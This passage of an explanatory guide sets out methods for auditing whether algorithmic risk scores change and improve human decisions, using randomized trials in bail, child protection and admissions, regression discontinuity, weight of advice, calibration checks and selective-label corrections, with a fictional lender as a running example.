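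The remaining check is whether overrides turn out to be right, and four overrides would be far too few to judge. Suppose instead that over several years Fernhill's officers approve 400 applicants whose scores indicated a 12 to 15 per cent risk of default. If only 6 per cent default, the officers probably saw something the score did not reflect. If 14 per cent default, they did no better than the score, and most of those approvals exceeded the risk Fernhill was willing to take.

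However, outcomes are usually available for only one direction of override. Fernhill, for example, sees repayments only from people it lent to. This problem, called selective labels, also affects Allegheny. Among the investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, against 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that workers had good reason not to rely on the displayed score. But the decision to open a case is also a judgement by county staff, and nobody visited the families workers had screened out. In Spain, raising a woman's risk level brings her more protection, so if no attack follows, the officer may have been wrong about the danger or the protection may have worked.

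## How can an audit test whether a different score would have changed the decision?

An auditor can test whether a different score would have changed decisions across groups of cases, which an override log cannot show. If a coin toss determines what reviewers see, the two groups of cases will differ only by chance, so any difference in decisions too large to be chance must come from the score. Researchers have run such experiments in a criminal court, a child protection agency and a university admissions office. Where an experiment is impossible, an auditor can sometimes use an existing cut-off instead of the coin toss.

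### Hiding the score in half of the cases

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides shortly after an arrest whether the person may leave on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or must deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula combines these scores with other information and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

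In the experiment reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only when the case number was even. In the other cases, the judge had only the usual papers, such as a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival and prosecutors could not influence the numbers, so the assignment was as good as random. The analysis covers 1,891 cases, all before the same judge.

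The effect of showing the score is

*E[D(shown) − D(hidden)]*

where D is 1 for cash bail and 0 for a signature bond. The difference between the two groups' cash bail rates estimates it. The percentages below come from counts that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published for the same trial:

| | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
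|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's agreement with the PSA's recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge can only start or stop agreeing by making a different decision, so the printout probably changed at least 5 or 6 decisions in every 100. This influence barely shows in the overall cash bail rate, which rose by 0.4 points (95 per cent interval about −3.5 to 4.3). The judge became more lenient where the PSA recommended leniency and harsher where it recommended cash bail, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

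The judge's decisions matched about 70 per cent of the recommendations even when the judge had not seen them. An auditor with only the log of cases in which the judge saw the PSA would find 75.5 per cent agreement, nearly all of which would have occurred anyway.

Hiding a score measures how often it changes the decision a reviewer would have made without it, but a different score could change far more decisions. Suppose Fernhill's officers copy every recommendation they see, but would make the same decision in 90 of 100 cases without one. Hiding the score would change 10 decisions, while a score on the other side of the cut-off would have changed all 100. Hiding the score is therefore a better test of whether the tool makes a difference than of whether the officers exercise any judgement when they use it.

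### Whether the judge's decisions improved

The same trial can also show whether the PSA led to better decisions. Because of selective labels, nobody knows how often the judge demanded bail from people who would have returned to court without it. But Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the trial can still measure how much the PSA *changed* that rate.

Random assignment gives both groups about the same share of people who would return to court if released on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets a signature bond or needlessly faces cash bail. If fewer of them get a signature bond when the judge sees the PSA, the number facing bail needlessly must have risen by the same amount:

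*change in needless bail = −(change in signature bonds for people who return)*

The share of cases in which the person got a signature bond and returned to court fell from 51.64 per cent with the PSA hidden to 51.05 per cent with it shown, so needless bail rose by 0.59 points. The share in which the person got a signature bond and missed court also rose, from 23.12 to 23.31 per cent. Together, the two kinds of error increased by 0.78 points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. The trial therefore gives no sign that the PSA improved the judge's decisions, though it was too small to rule out a moderate improvement or decline.

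This calculation assumes that the PSA affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, a judge told someone that the PSA rated them likely to miss court, which might change what that person did next. The calculation also treats cash bail as the correct decision for everyone who would miss court on a signature bond, even those who would also have missed it on cash bail.

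Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the PSA's recommendations would have performed without a judge. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, the PSA alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who did not need it. The judge seems to have had good reason to reject many of the PSA's recommendations.

Hiding a score from a reviewer is easiest to defend ethically when nobody knows whether the score helps and the reviewer still has all the usual information. Even so, whether a case number was odd or even may have determined whether some people in Dane County had to find money for bail.

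### When the average number of decisions stays the same

The child protection trial in *Better Together?* tested a score with far more decision-makers. In a large Colorado county, about 170 workers, meeting in teams of around five, decided which reported families to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned the families of 4,681 children to have their risk scores shown or hidden. A family that was reported again stayed in its original group. If the researchers had randomized each report separately, many families whose scores were first hidden would eventually have had them shown.

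Access to the scores did not change the total number of investigations or shift them towards high-scoring children. An audit of these figures alone would have found no influence. But the researchers also had statewide hospital records. Children whose scores were visible to the teams had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Teams with access to the scores investigated more of the children who came to harm and fewer of those in better health.

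The teams' notes suggest how this happened. Because a number already summarised the family's history, the teams talked more about family structure and recent changes at home. The score may therefore have mattered mainly because it freed their attention for other topics. In that case, hiding the score would change some decisions that replacing a 14 with a 17 would not. The reverse happens with Fernhill's copying officers, so an audit may need to test both hiding the score and changing it.

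The trial measured the effect of having access to the score, but teams recorded consulting it in only about 73 per cent of cases. Assuming that access makes no difference when nobody consults the score, the effect of consulting it is the effect of access divided by 0.73, or about 0.07 standard deviations on the harm index. For 11 per cent of the children whose scores should have been visible, workers tried to open the score but the system was temporarily unavailable. These children fared about as well as those in the comparison group, which supports the assumption.

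The comparison group went without a tool that now appears to have protected children. Nobody knew that at the start, and the county made the scores available for every reported family when the trial ended.

### Showing one of two scores

Changing the score on the screen tests more directly whether it decides the outcome, but an organisation cannot knowingly make some people look worse than they are. The software fault in Allegheny County did this by accident, though not at random. Lee and colleagues found a more acceptable way to change the score in their university experiment.

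One of the two models was trained on applications from 2020–21, and the other on those and the previous year's. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant from 2020–21, the first model ranked the admitted one higher 86.9 per cent of the time and the second 87.8 per cent. The second model's small advantage might not last, because admissions practice changes and some of its data were older, so neither model was clearly better for the coming year.

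Both models scored each of the 19,545 applications, and a random draw determined which score the admissions officers saw. The officers did not know which model had produced it. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73.2 per cent), differing by about two points on the ten-point scale. For these applicants, the draw determined whether officers saw the higher or the lower score. Lee and colleagues could therefore estimate the algorithmic sensitivity of admissions, AS = E[Y(high) − Y(low)], which is the average effect on admission of showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one.

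They compared admission rates separately for applicants the first model favoured and applicants the second favoured, then averaged the two differences. This prevents a general difference between the models from distorting the result.

| | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model scored higher (7,166) | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 |
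| Second model scored higher (7,139) | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 |
| All disagreements (14,305) | 4.38% | 3.96% | 0.42 |

The standard error of the overall estimate is 0.33 points, so the 95 per cent interval is

*0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33 = −0.23 to 1.07 percentage points.*

The interval includes zero, so the experiment did not detect an effect. It excludes an average effect much above one percentage point, but even a smaller effect would matter to applicants because only about 4 per cent of them got in. Compared with the 3.96 per cent admitted when officers saw the lower score, an increase of 1.07 points would improve an applicant's chances by 27 per cent, and the central estimate of 0.42 points would improve them by 11 per cent. The experiment shows that the choice of model did not determine most results, but it does not rule out harm from that choice.

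If officers were responding to the scores, larger gaps between them should have had larger effects, but Lee and colleagues found no such pattern. The admission rates printed in their breakdown suggest that it reverses the signs of the effects for applicants whom the first model scored higher, but correcting this does not reveal a pattern either. The better score raised the admission rate by about 2.4 points when the gap was three places and lowered it by about 4.3 when the gap was five. Officers are unlikely to have reacted in such opposite ways, so chance is a better explanation.

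The lack of a detectable effect could mean that officers gave the score little weight. Or they may have taken it seriously but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same, in which case a change from 2 to 9 could still have influenced them. The two models rarely disagreed by that much, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The university also used no cut-off, so the result does not apply to systems that use scores to decide which applications get read. If a university rejected the lowest-scoring 30% of applicants unread, the same disagreements between models would determine whose applications the officers read, however independent the officers were.

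A gate requires a different test. An auditor can run two defensible models on the same applicants and count those who pass one but fail the other. To learn how many final results depend on the gate, the organisation has to let some rejected cases through. Fernhill could add 100 of its 950 rejected job applications, chosen at random and unmarked, to the hiring manager's pile. If she invited four of them to interview, she would probably have invited about 38 of all 950 if the gate had not rejected them.

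Lee and colleagues had ethical approval, and the university's admissions leaders helped design the experiment because they wanted to know how sensitive their staff were to the scores. Both models were defensible, so nobody received a score from a model known to be worse. The researchers acknowledge that the design still had real consequences for applicants whose less favourable score was shown. An auditor can avoid such consequences by using copies of closed cases, although reviewers who know that nothing depends on their decision may behave differently.

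### From an average effect to decisiveness

Because opposite reactions cancel in an average, decisiveness can be larger than algorithmic sensitivity but never smaller, ignoring the sign:

*decisiveness ≥ |AS|*

The success rates with each score also set an upper limit on how often the score is decisive. Everyone whose result depends on the score succeeds with only one of the two scores, so their share cannot exceed the sum of the rates. In the admissions experiment, the estimated rates were 4.38 and 3.96 per cent. Ignoring sampling error, the score was decisive for between 0.42 and 8.34 per cent of the applicants on whom the models disagreed. At the upper limit, every admission in this group would have depended on which score the officers saw. The averages alone do not rule this out, but it is hard to believe, because officers would have had to favour the worse score almost as often as the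 better one.

An auditor can often raise the lower limit by dividing the cases into groups before comparing them. If a score helps one group and hurts another, the two effects no longer cancel:

*decisiveness ≥ Σ (share of cases in group) × |AS in group|*

In the bail trial, dividing the cases by recommendation revealed changes that did not show up in the overall cash bail rate. The groups must depend on facts that existed before anyone saw the score. An auditor should not group cases by how long the reviewer spent on them, for example, because the score may have changed that time.

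Dividing the cases into too many groups creates false evidence of influence, because the total ignores the direction of each effect and so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. Lee and colleagues report results for twelve groups, defined by which model scored higher and by how much. Adding up the sizes of these effects gives a decisiveness of at least 1.4 per cent, more than three times the overall sensitivity. But even if the scores had no effect, groups of these sizes would produce a total of about 0.8 per cent by chance. An auditor should therefore choose a few groups in advance, for reasons unrelated to the results.

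### The jump at a cut-off

Many organisations will not allow an experiment, but their cut-off may already have created something similar. Fernhill's software recommends approval for an applicant with a score of 9.9 per cent and refusal for one with 10.1. The two present almost the same risk. If officers refuse far more of the applicants just above the cut-off than just below it, the change in the recommendation is probably responsible. This method is called regression discontinuity. With D equal to 1 for a refusal and c for the cut-off, the quantity of interest is

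*jump = (refusal rate just above c) − (refusal rate just below c).*

Suppose the refusal rate rises gradually with the score, reaches 30 per cent just below the cut-off, and jumps to 85 per cent just above it. The jump is 55 points, so the recommendation was decisive for at least 55 per cent of applicants near the cut-off. Auditors usually fit a separate line to the refusal rates on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off, because otherwise they might mistake part of the gradual rise for a jump.

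The design is *sharp* if crossing the cut-off determines what happens to a person and *fuzzy* if it only makes one result more likely. An automatic gate is normally sharp, but a human with a real right to override makes it fuzzy. The size of the jump at the cut-off then measures how much the score affects the decision, which is what the audit is testing. Researchers also use the jump to estimate how a decision affects people. If the rate of later bankruptcy also rises by 2.2 percentage points at Fernhill's cut-off, they divide 2.2 by 0.55, the jump in the refusal rate. The result suggests that refusal raises the risk of bankruptcy by 4 percentage points among applicants whose result depended on the recommendation. This estimate is valid only if crossing the cut-off affects applicants solely through the refusal and never makes an officer less likely to refuse.

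The comparison is fair only if applicants just above and just below the cut-off are alike in other ways. An officer who wants to approve a borderline applicant might re-enter the income until the score falls to 9.9 per cent. The group below would then include applicants whom officers already favoured, and the jump would look too large. An unusually high number of cases just below the cut-off suggests that this may have happened. The recommendation must also be the only thing that changes at the cut-off. If every score above 10 per cent also requires a supervisor's signature, the jump measures the combined effect of the recommendation and the extra paperwork.

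Many rules use more than one number. Fernhill might recommend refusal only if the score is above 10 per cent and the applicant's debts exceed half their income. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) describes a method for such rules, which requires the auditor to be able to run the algorithm. The auditor changes each applicant's data slightly, many times, and records how often the algorithm recommends refusal. If it always or never does, the applicant is too far from the boundary to be useful. The auditor then compares applicants who had similar proportions of simulated refusals but received different actual recommendations.

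Narita and Yata applied the method to the American government's Covid-19 relief for hospitals, which used a formula to determine eligibility. Eligibility raised a hospital's funding by about $14 million on average. Among hospitals near the eligibility boundary, the estimates showed that extra funding led to no increase in the number of Covid-19 patients treated, and possibly a decrease. A simple comparison had suggested that each additional $1 million allowed a hospital to treat 5.58 more patients, but it was misleading because hospitals that received more money differed in other ways. An auditor who compares all of Fernhill's high-scoring applicants with all its low-scoring ones would make the same mistake.

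Regression discontinuity measures influence only near the cut-off. Fernhill's officers might read borderline files carefully but sign every refusal at a score of 45 per cent without reading the file. The jump at the cut-off would then understate how much they depend on the score. The method can also miss influence near the cut-off, because officers who ignore the recommendation but grow steadily more cautious as the score rises would produce no jump. However, the method changes nothing for the people concerned, so its main ethical risk is that the auditor needs access to their records.

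### Scores measured more than once

Hospitals often recalculate a patient's risk score several times during a stay and alert staff whenever it passes a cut-off. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows that evaluating such a system using each patient's highest score can give the wrong answer if the first alert changes later scores, even though the highest score correctly indicates whether the patient ever triggered an alert.

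Suppose a patient's first score is just above the cut-off. The patient is treated because of the alert, the second score falls, and the highest score remains just above the cut-off. A similar patient whose first score is just below the cut-off gets no early treatment. That patient's second score rises well above the cut-off, so the highest score is too far from it to count in the comparison. The group just above the cut-off therefore includes some patients who were about to get much sicker, but similar patients are missing from the group just below.

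In one of Hait's examples, treatment reduces the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points, but the comparison shows an increase of 1 point. More data make the wrong estimate look more reliable. In simulations of one version of the problem, 95 per cent intervals included the true effect 81.5 per cent of the time with 20,000 patients, but only 32.5 per cent with 200,000. Counting the cases on each side of the cut-off may not reveal the problem, because if alerts raise some later scores and lower others, the counts can match exactly even though the kinds of patient differ.

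An audit can avoid this problem by using each patient's first score, which no alert can have affected. In Hait's main example, half the patients whose first score is just below the cut-off are treated later anyway, so crossing the cut-off raises the chance of treatment by only 50 percentage points. It lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 2 percentage points, and dividing that by 0.5 gives the true effect of treatment, a 4-point reduction. This calculation works only if early and late treatment are equally effective.

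Hait analyses a mathematical model and does not claim that any published study is wrong, although a 2024 evaluation of a hospital alert did use the highest score. The same problem could arise wherever a review leads to a new score. If Fernhill's officers correct missing credit limits and have the software rescore the applicant, an auditor should use the first score the officer saw.

### Recording a first judgement

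If reviewers estimate a risk themselves before they see the score, an auditor can measure how far the score moves them. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)*

Suppose an officer reads Ms Osei's file and estimates her risk of default at 6 per cent, then sees the software's estimate of 12 per cent and settles on 9. The weight the officer gave the software's estimate is (9 − 6) / (12 − 6) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the officer had stayed at 6 and 1 if the officer had moved to 12. Lee and colleagues mention earlier research in which lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person.

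A score can move an estimate without changing the decision. Fernhill's cut-off is 10 per cent, so the officer who settles on 9 per cent should still approve the loan. With these numbers, the decision changes only if the weight on the score exceeds (10 − 6) / (12 − 6), or about 0.67.

The average weight that officers give a score is a poor guide to how often it changes their decisions. Suppose 100 officers each start with an estimate of 6 per cent and then see a score of 12 per cent. If each gives the score a weight of 0.5, they all end at 9 per cent and nobody refuses the loan. If 50 ignore the score and 50 adopt it completely, the average weight is still 0.5, but 50 officers now refuse. An auditor should look at the full range of weights and at how many estimates cross the cut-off.

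The formula also works poorly when the first estimate is close to the advice. If an officer starts at 11, sees 12 and ends at 13, the weight is 2. If the officer starts at 12, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Officers may also revise an estimate because they have thought about it again. To separate this from the effect of the score, some officers should make a second estimate without seeing a score.

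Asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the score carries little ethical risk, since they still get all their information and may decide better. But committing to a view first makes people less likely to anchor on the score, so the weight of advice may understate the score's influence in an office where reviewers normally see it from the start.

### Reviewers who change during the trial

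Most of these experiments assume that what a reviewer sees in one case does not affect the next. That is doubtful when the same person decides hundreds of cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model three ways a trial could change how reviewers respond to a score. Reviewers may rely on the score more when they see it more often. They may stop responding if it flags more high-risk cases than they can handle. They may also lose trust in it after seeing it make mistakes, if they learn the outcomes in time.

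The first effect can make a trial understate a score's influence. Suppose that for 20 per cent of all applicants, Fernhill's software recommends refusal when an officer would otherwise approve, and that it never recommends approval when an officer would otherwise refuse. The probability that an officer follows one of these recommendations to refuse is 0.2 plus 0.4 times the share of cases in which a score appears. If the trial shows scores in half the cases, that probability is 0.4, and showing a score raises the chance of refusal by 0.4 × 20, or 8 percentage points. Once Fernhill shows scores in every case, the probability is 0.6 and the increase is 12 points.

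Workload can have the opposite effect. Suppose instead that the probability is 0.5 minus 0.4 times the share of all cases in which the officer sees a high-risk warning, and that half of all scores are high. During the trial, officers see one in a quarter of their cases, so the probability is 0.4 and the effect is again 8 points. With scores in every case, the probability falls to 0.3 and the effect to 6 points. Fernhill therefore could not tell from a trial effect of 8 points whether to expect more or less influence after full introduction.

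Raji and Liu simulated these reactions with data from the Dane County trial. One simulation compared two ways of assigning the PSA to a pair of judges. In the first, each judge saw it in half their cases; in the second, one judge always saw it and the other never did. For some groups of defendants, the estimated effect differed up to tenfold between the two. Because Raji and Liu built the reactions into the simulation, it shows how much such behaviour could matter but is not evidence that the real judge behaved this way.

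Imai and colleagues tested whether showing the PSA in one case affected decisions in later ones and found no clear sign that it did. Their test compared different orders of the same cases. Raji and Liu point out that it could not detect an effect of the overall share of cases with a score, because that share is the same in every order. In the child protection trial, the benefits were similar in the first three quarters of the period, which gives no sign that reliance grew or faded, but the estimates were imprecise.

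Randomising reviewers instead of cases better shows the effects of using scores in every case, since some officers then always see a score and others never do. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) adds the option of randomising whole clusters of decision-makers, such as offices, which also prevents officers who see scores from passing on what they have learned to colleagues who don't.

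The disadvantage is that reviewers differ much more than two large random groups of cases do. If Fernhill had eight officers and showed scores to four of them, one unusually strict officer could make the scores appear to cause refusals. More cases per officer would not solve this, so the number of officers limits what such a trial can detect. A small lender may do better to randomise cases, change the share shown with a score each month, and check whether officers respond differently as that share rises.

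## What do calibration checks add?

Calibration checks test whether scores were right by comparing them with what happened later. An experiment can show that a score changes decisions, but not whether the score was right. If a Fernhill officer refuses Ms Osei because her score is 12 per cent, it matters whether 12 per cent of people with that score default.

### From a diagram to a single number

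Let S be the score, and let Y be 1 if the borrower defaults within two years and 0 otherwise. The score is calibrated if, for every value s,

*P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.*

Suppose Fernhill once lent to all of its 1,000 applicants as a test, and its model gave only three different scores:

| Score | Applicants | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 12% | 300 | 24 | 8% |
| 30% | 100 | 36 | 36% |

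A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and the default rate on the vertical axis. If the score is calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the middle point lies below the diagonal, because the score overstates the risk there, and the last point lies above it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of people and ignoring the direction:

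*ECE = Σ (share of people in group) × |default rate − average score|*

For Fernhill this is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

Real models give many different scores, so an auditor has to group them into ranges, called bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose 500 applicants with scores of 8 per cent default at a rate of 12 per cent, and 500 with scores of 12 per cent default at a rate of 8 per cent. In a single bin from 0 to 20 per cent, the average score and the default rate are both 10 per cent, so the ECE is zero. Yet with a cut-off of 10 per cent, the software makes the wrong recommendation for all 1,000 applicants.

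Narrow bins contain too few people. With 50 borrowers in each bin, even a perfectly calibrated score of 10 per cent would miss by about 3 points on average through chance alone. Because the ECE ignores direction, these misses don't cancel out. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes bins with equal numbers of people as a less biased alternative to bins of equal width. But according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can estimate this kind of error reliably without further assumptions. An auditor should therefore at least report the result for several sets of bins, as *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) does for clinical models, using between 5 and 50 bins.

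The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between score and outcome:

*Brier score = average of (S − Y)²*

Lower is better. Fernhill's is 0.07446, and it splits into three parts:

*Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.00084 − 0.00828 + 0.08190*

Reliability is the average squared gap between score and default rate, so despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution measures how much the three groups' default rates differ from the overall rate of 9 per cent. Uncertainty is 0.09 × 0.91, which depends only on how common default is.

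The split shows why good calibration is not enough. If the model gave all 1,000 applicants a score of 9 per cent, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its resolution would be zero. Fernhill would approve everyone, including the 100 applicants whose default rate is 36 per cent.

### Errors near the cut-off

When a score works as a gate, an error matters if it puts people on the wrong side of the cut-off. If applicants with a score of 45 per cent actually default at a rate of 35 per cent, Fernhill should still refuse them. If applicants with a score of 12 per cent actually default at a rate of 8 per cent, Fernhill's rule would approve them. The first error is more than twice as large, so it counts for more in the ECE if the groups are the same size, but only the second changes a recommendation.

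Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose a measure for decisions with a cut-off. For every possible range of scores, they compare the predicted number of defaults with the actual number and divide the difference by the total number of applicants. The largest result is the cutoff calibration error. In the table above, it comes from the 300 applicants with scores of 12 per cent. The model predicted 36 defaults among them and there were 24, so the error is 12 / 1,000, or 0.012.

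They prove that moving the cut-off on the same score can reduce the loss by at most twice this error, so if the error is small, no other cut-off would do much better. The loss here weighs the two kinds of mistake by their relative seriousness. Unlike the ECE, this error can be estimated well from ordinary amounts of data. But it covers every possible cut-off, and an auditor who knows that Fernhill's cut-off is 10 per cent can look directly at scores from 8 to 10 and from 10 to 12, and should never put the two ranges in one bin.

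Some scores, like the 1-to-10 score in the Swedish mammography trial, are ranks rather than probabilities. An auditor can still check how often the outcome occurs at each rank, especially on either side of the gate.

### Calibration within groups

A score can be calibrated overall but wrong for everyone. Suppose 1,000 Fernhill applicants have a score of 12 per cent. Half of them recently moved to the country and have short credit histories, and 8 per cent of these newcomers default. Of the other half, 16 per cent default. The overall rate is exactly 12 per cent. To find the error, the auditor has to check each group g separately:

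*P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s*

The usefulness of a calibration check depends on the outcome it uses. Researchers found that a medical-cost score of the kind Liu and colleagues mention was well calibrated to later costs for both Black and white patients. But Black patients typically had lower costs than white patients with similar health needs, because they faced barriers to getting care. When researchers used more direct measures of health, they found large racial disparities in the same score.

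Calibration within groups also tends to conflict with another idea of fairness, which is that a system should make mistakes equally often in each group. In this example, the score is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000, and Fernhill refuses everyone above 10 per cent:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 5%, approved | 800, of whom 40 default | 400, of whom 20 default |
| Score 20%, refused | 200, of whom 40 would default | 600, of whom 120 would default |
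| Good payers refused | 160 of 920 (17%) | 480 of 860 (56%) |
| Defaulters approved | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 140 (14%) |

A good payer in group B is three times as likely to be refused as one in group A, although a score of 20 per cent means the same risk in both. The reason is arithmetic. Let p be a group's default rate, v the share of refused people who would default, and m the share of defaulters who get approved. The share of good payers who get refused is then

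*[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m).*

In both groups v is 20 per cent. Even if m were also equal, the result would differ, because p is 8 per cent in group A and 14 per cent in group B. A calibrated score avoids the conflict only if the groups default equally often, the score predicts perfectly, or the scores of the refused people happen to have the required distribution.

This conflict is behind much of the argument about COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. As Liu and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica found that the score had similar overall accuracy for Black and white defendants, but when it was wrong, it was more often too high for Black defendants. A calibration check cannot show which kind of equality matters more, so an auditor should report on both kinds and let the people responsible for the policy defend their choice.

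### Outcomes that nobody sees

So far Fernhill has lent to everyone. Normally, selective labels limit it to the outcomes of people it approves.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the effect can be. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, found that 39 per cent of its accepted loans went bad, meaning the customer fell behind for at least three months in a row. It had also approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66 per cent of those went bad. Monedo had historically accepted 20 to 40 per cent of applications, so if the random sample was typical, between 73 and 84 per cent of the applications it rejected would have gone bad.

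When officers' judgement keeps a score from being decisive, it also makes the score's calibration harder to check. If Fernhill followed the score automatically, it would have no outcomes for applicants with scores above 10 per cent, but its outcomes below that would be a fair sample of people with those scores. If officers can override the score, Fernhill also gets some outcomes above the cut-off, but only for people the officers picked. Suppose officers approve 100 of 500 applicants with scores of 12 per cent, choosing those with good savings, and five of the 100 default. That 5 per cent default rate may mean that the score is too high, or only that the officers chose well.

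Repayment data are also missing for applicants who turn down a loan offer. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) examines 372,346 applications for personal loans at an Australian bank. Only about a third led to a loan, and some of the other applicants had turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because a competitor had made them a better one.

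### Outcomes that the decision changes

Liu and colleagues distinguish predictions that can affect the outcome from those that can't. Taking an umbrella because of a forecast doesn't change whether it rains, so the forecast is easy to check. But a doctor who treats a patient because of a risk score may prevent the illness it predicted. Suppose 200 patients each have a 30 per cent risk of falling ill without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. If all of them are treated, about 30 fall ill instead of 60, and a score that correctly gave their untreated risk looks twice as high as it should be.

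Decisions can also make predictions come true. If Fernhill charged high-scoring borrowers more interest, some might default because of the higher payments, and a score that was too high would look accurate.

An auditor therefore has to specify which decision the score assumes. For a risk without treatment, the condition becomes

*P(Y(0) = 1 | S = s) = s,*

where Y(0) is the outcome if nobody intervenes. For everyone who did receive the intervention, Y(0) is unknown. In bail decisions this is obvious, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date.

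Even a score that meets this condition may be a poor guide to who should get help. Liu and colleagues describe an American programme that scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to need benefits, and required those with high scores to attend training and job services. The predicted duration was largely unrelated to how much people gained from the programme.

The two problems can occur together. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a decision-maker retrains a model using only the cases it accepted. All of those cases turn out well, so retraining pushes the model to its most extreme setting, and the data contain no evidence against this.

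### Scores that predict decisions

Some models predict what people decided in the past. The admissions scores that Lee and colleagues tested were probabilities of admission, so the model was calibrated at a score of 30 per cent if 30 per cent of applicants with that score had been admitted. Calibration would not show whether those applicants did well at university, or whether the university should have admitted them.

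If Fernhill trained a model on its officers' past refusals, and the officers had been too harsh on newcomers, the model would learn to be equally harsh. It would still pass a calibration check, both overall and within groups. Once officers began to follow its scores, their decisions could make it look more accurate. The first questions about any calibration result are therefore what Y was and whether someone who had seen the score could have determined it.

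### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to approve some people at random. *Expanding Credit Access Using Randomized Supply Decisions to Estimate Impacts* (Karlan and Zinman, 2006) describes an experiment in which a lender approved some applicants and rejected others by chance, and the extra loans were profitable. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* explains how to limit the risk. A model separates clearly good and clearly bad applicants from marginal ones, and only the marginal ones enter a lottery with known odds.

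Fernhill could apply this to its 500 applicants with scores of 12 per cent. Officers have approved 100, of whom five default, and refused 400. Fernhill now approves a random fifth of the refusals, which is 80 people, and seven of them default. Each of these stands for five refused applicants, so the estimated number of defaults is

*5 + (7 × 5) = 40,*

or 8 per cent of the 500. The score was too high, though not by as much as the officers' own approvals suggested. But with only 80 random approvals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent, so Fernhill would need several times as many to be confident.

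The estimate also assumes that staff respect the lottery and that the borrowers get ordinary terms. In *Expanding Credit Access*, the South African lender only encouraged its loan officers to approve the selected applicants. If Fernhill's officers quietly dropped the selected applicants they liked least, the sample would be biased again. The results would also apply only near the cut-off, which is where Fernhill most needs them. A lottery is much harder to defend when a mistake could kill someone, or when a loan would leave the borrower with debt they could not repay.

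An organisation can use lenient reviewers as a comparison without running a lottery, as long as it assigns cases to reviewers at random. Suppose a strict officer approves 20 per cent of applicants with a predicted default risk of 12 per cent, and 5 per cent of those approved default. A lenient colleague approves 80 per cent of such applicants, and 7 per cent of those approved default. The lenient officer's cases are a fair sample, so the default rate among all such applicants must be between 5.6 per cent (0.8 × 7), if nobody the lenient officer refused would have defaulted, and 25.6 per cent, if everyone refused would have.

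A single estimate needs stronger assumptions. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the extra 60 per cent of applicants default at about 7.7 per cent. Assuming the same rate for the remaining 20 per cent gives an overall default rate of 7.1 per cent. But applicants whom even a lenient officer refuses may be much riskier. Reviewers also rarely differ only in leniency, since one may care about savings and another about job history. Rambachan and colleagues consider a reviewer particularly unlikely to approve everyone whom a stricter one approves.

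When neither method is possible, an auditor can calculate bounds. With five defaults among 100 approvals and 400 unknown outcomes, the default rate for all 500 applicants is between 1 and 81 per cent, a range too wide to be useful. If we assume that refused applicants are at least as likely to default as approved ones, but at most twice as likely, the range narrows to between 5 and 9 per cent. Ignoring chance, the applicants belong below the cut-off unless those refused default more than 2.25 times as often as those approved. The auditor can then ask Fernhill's managers whether a ratio that high is believable.

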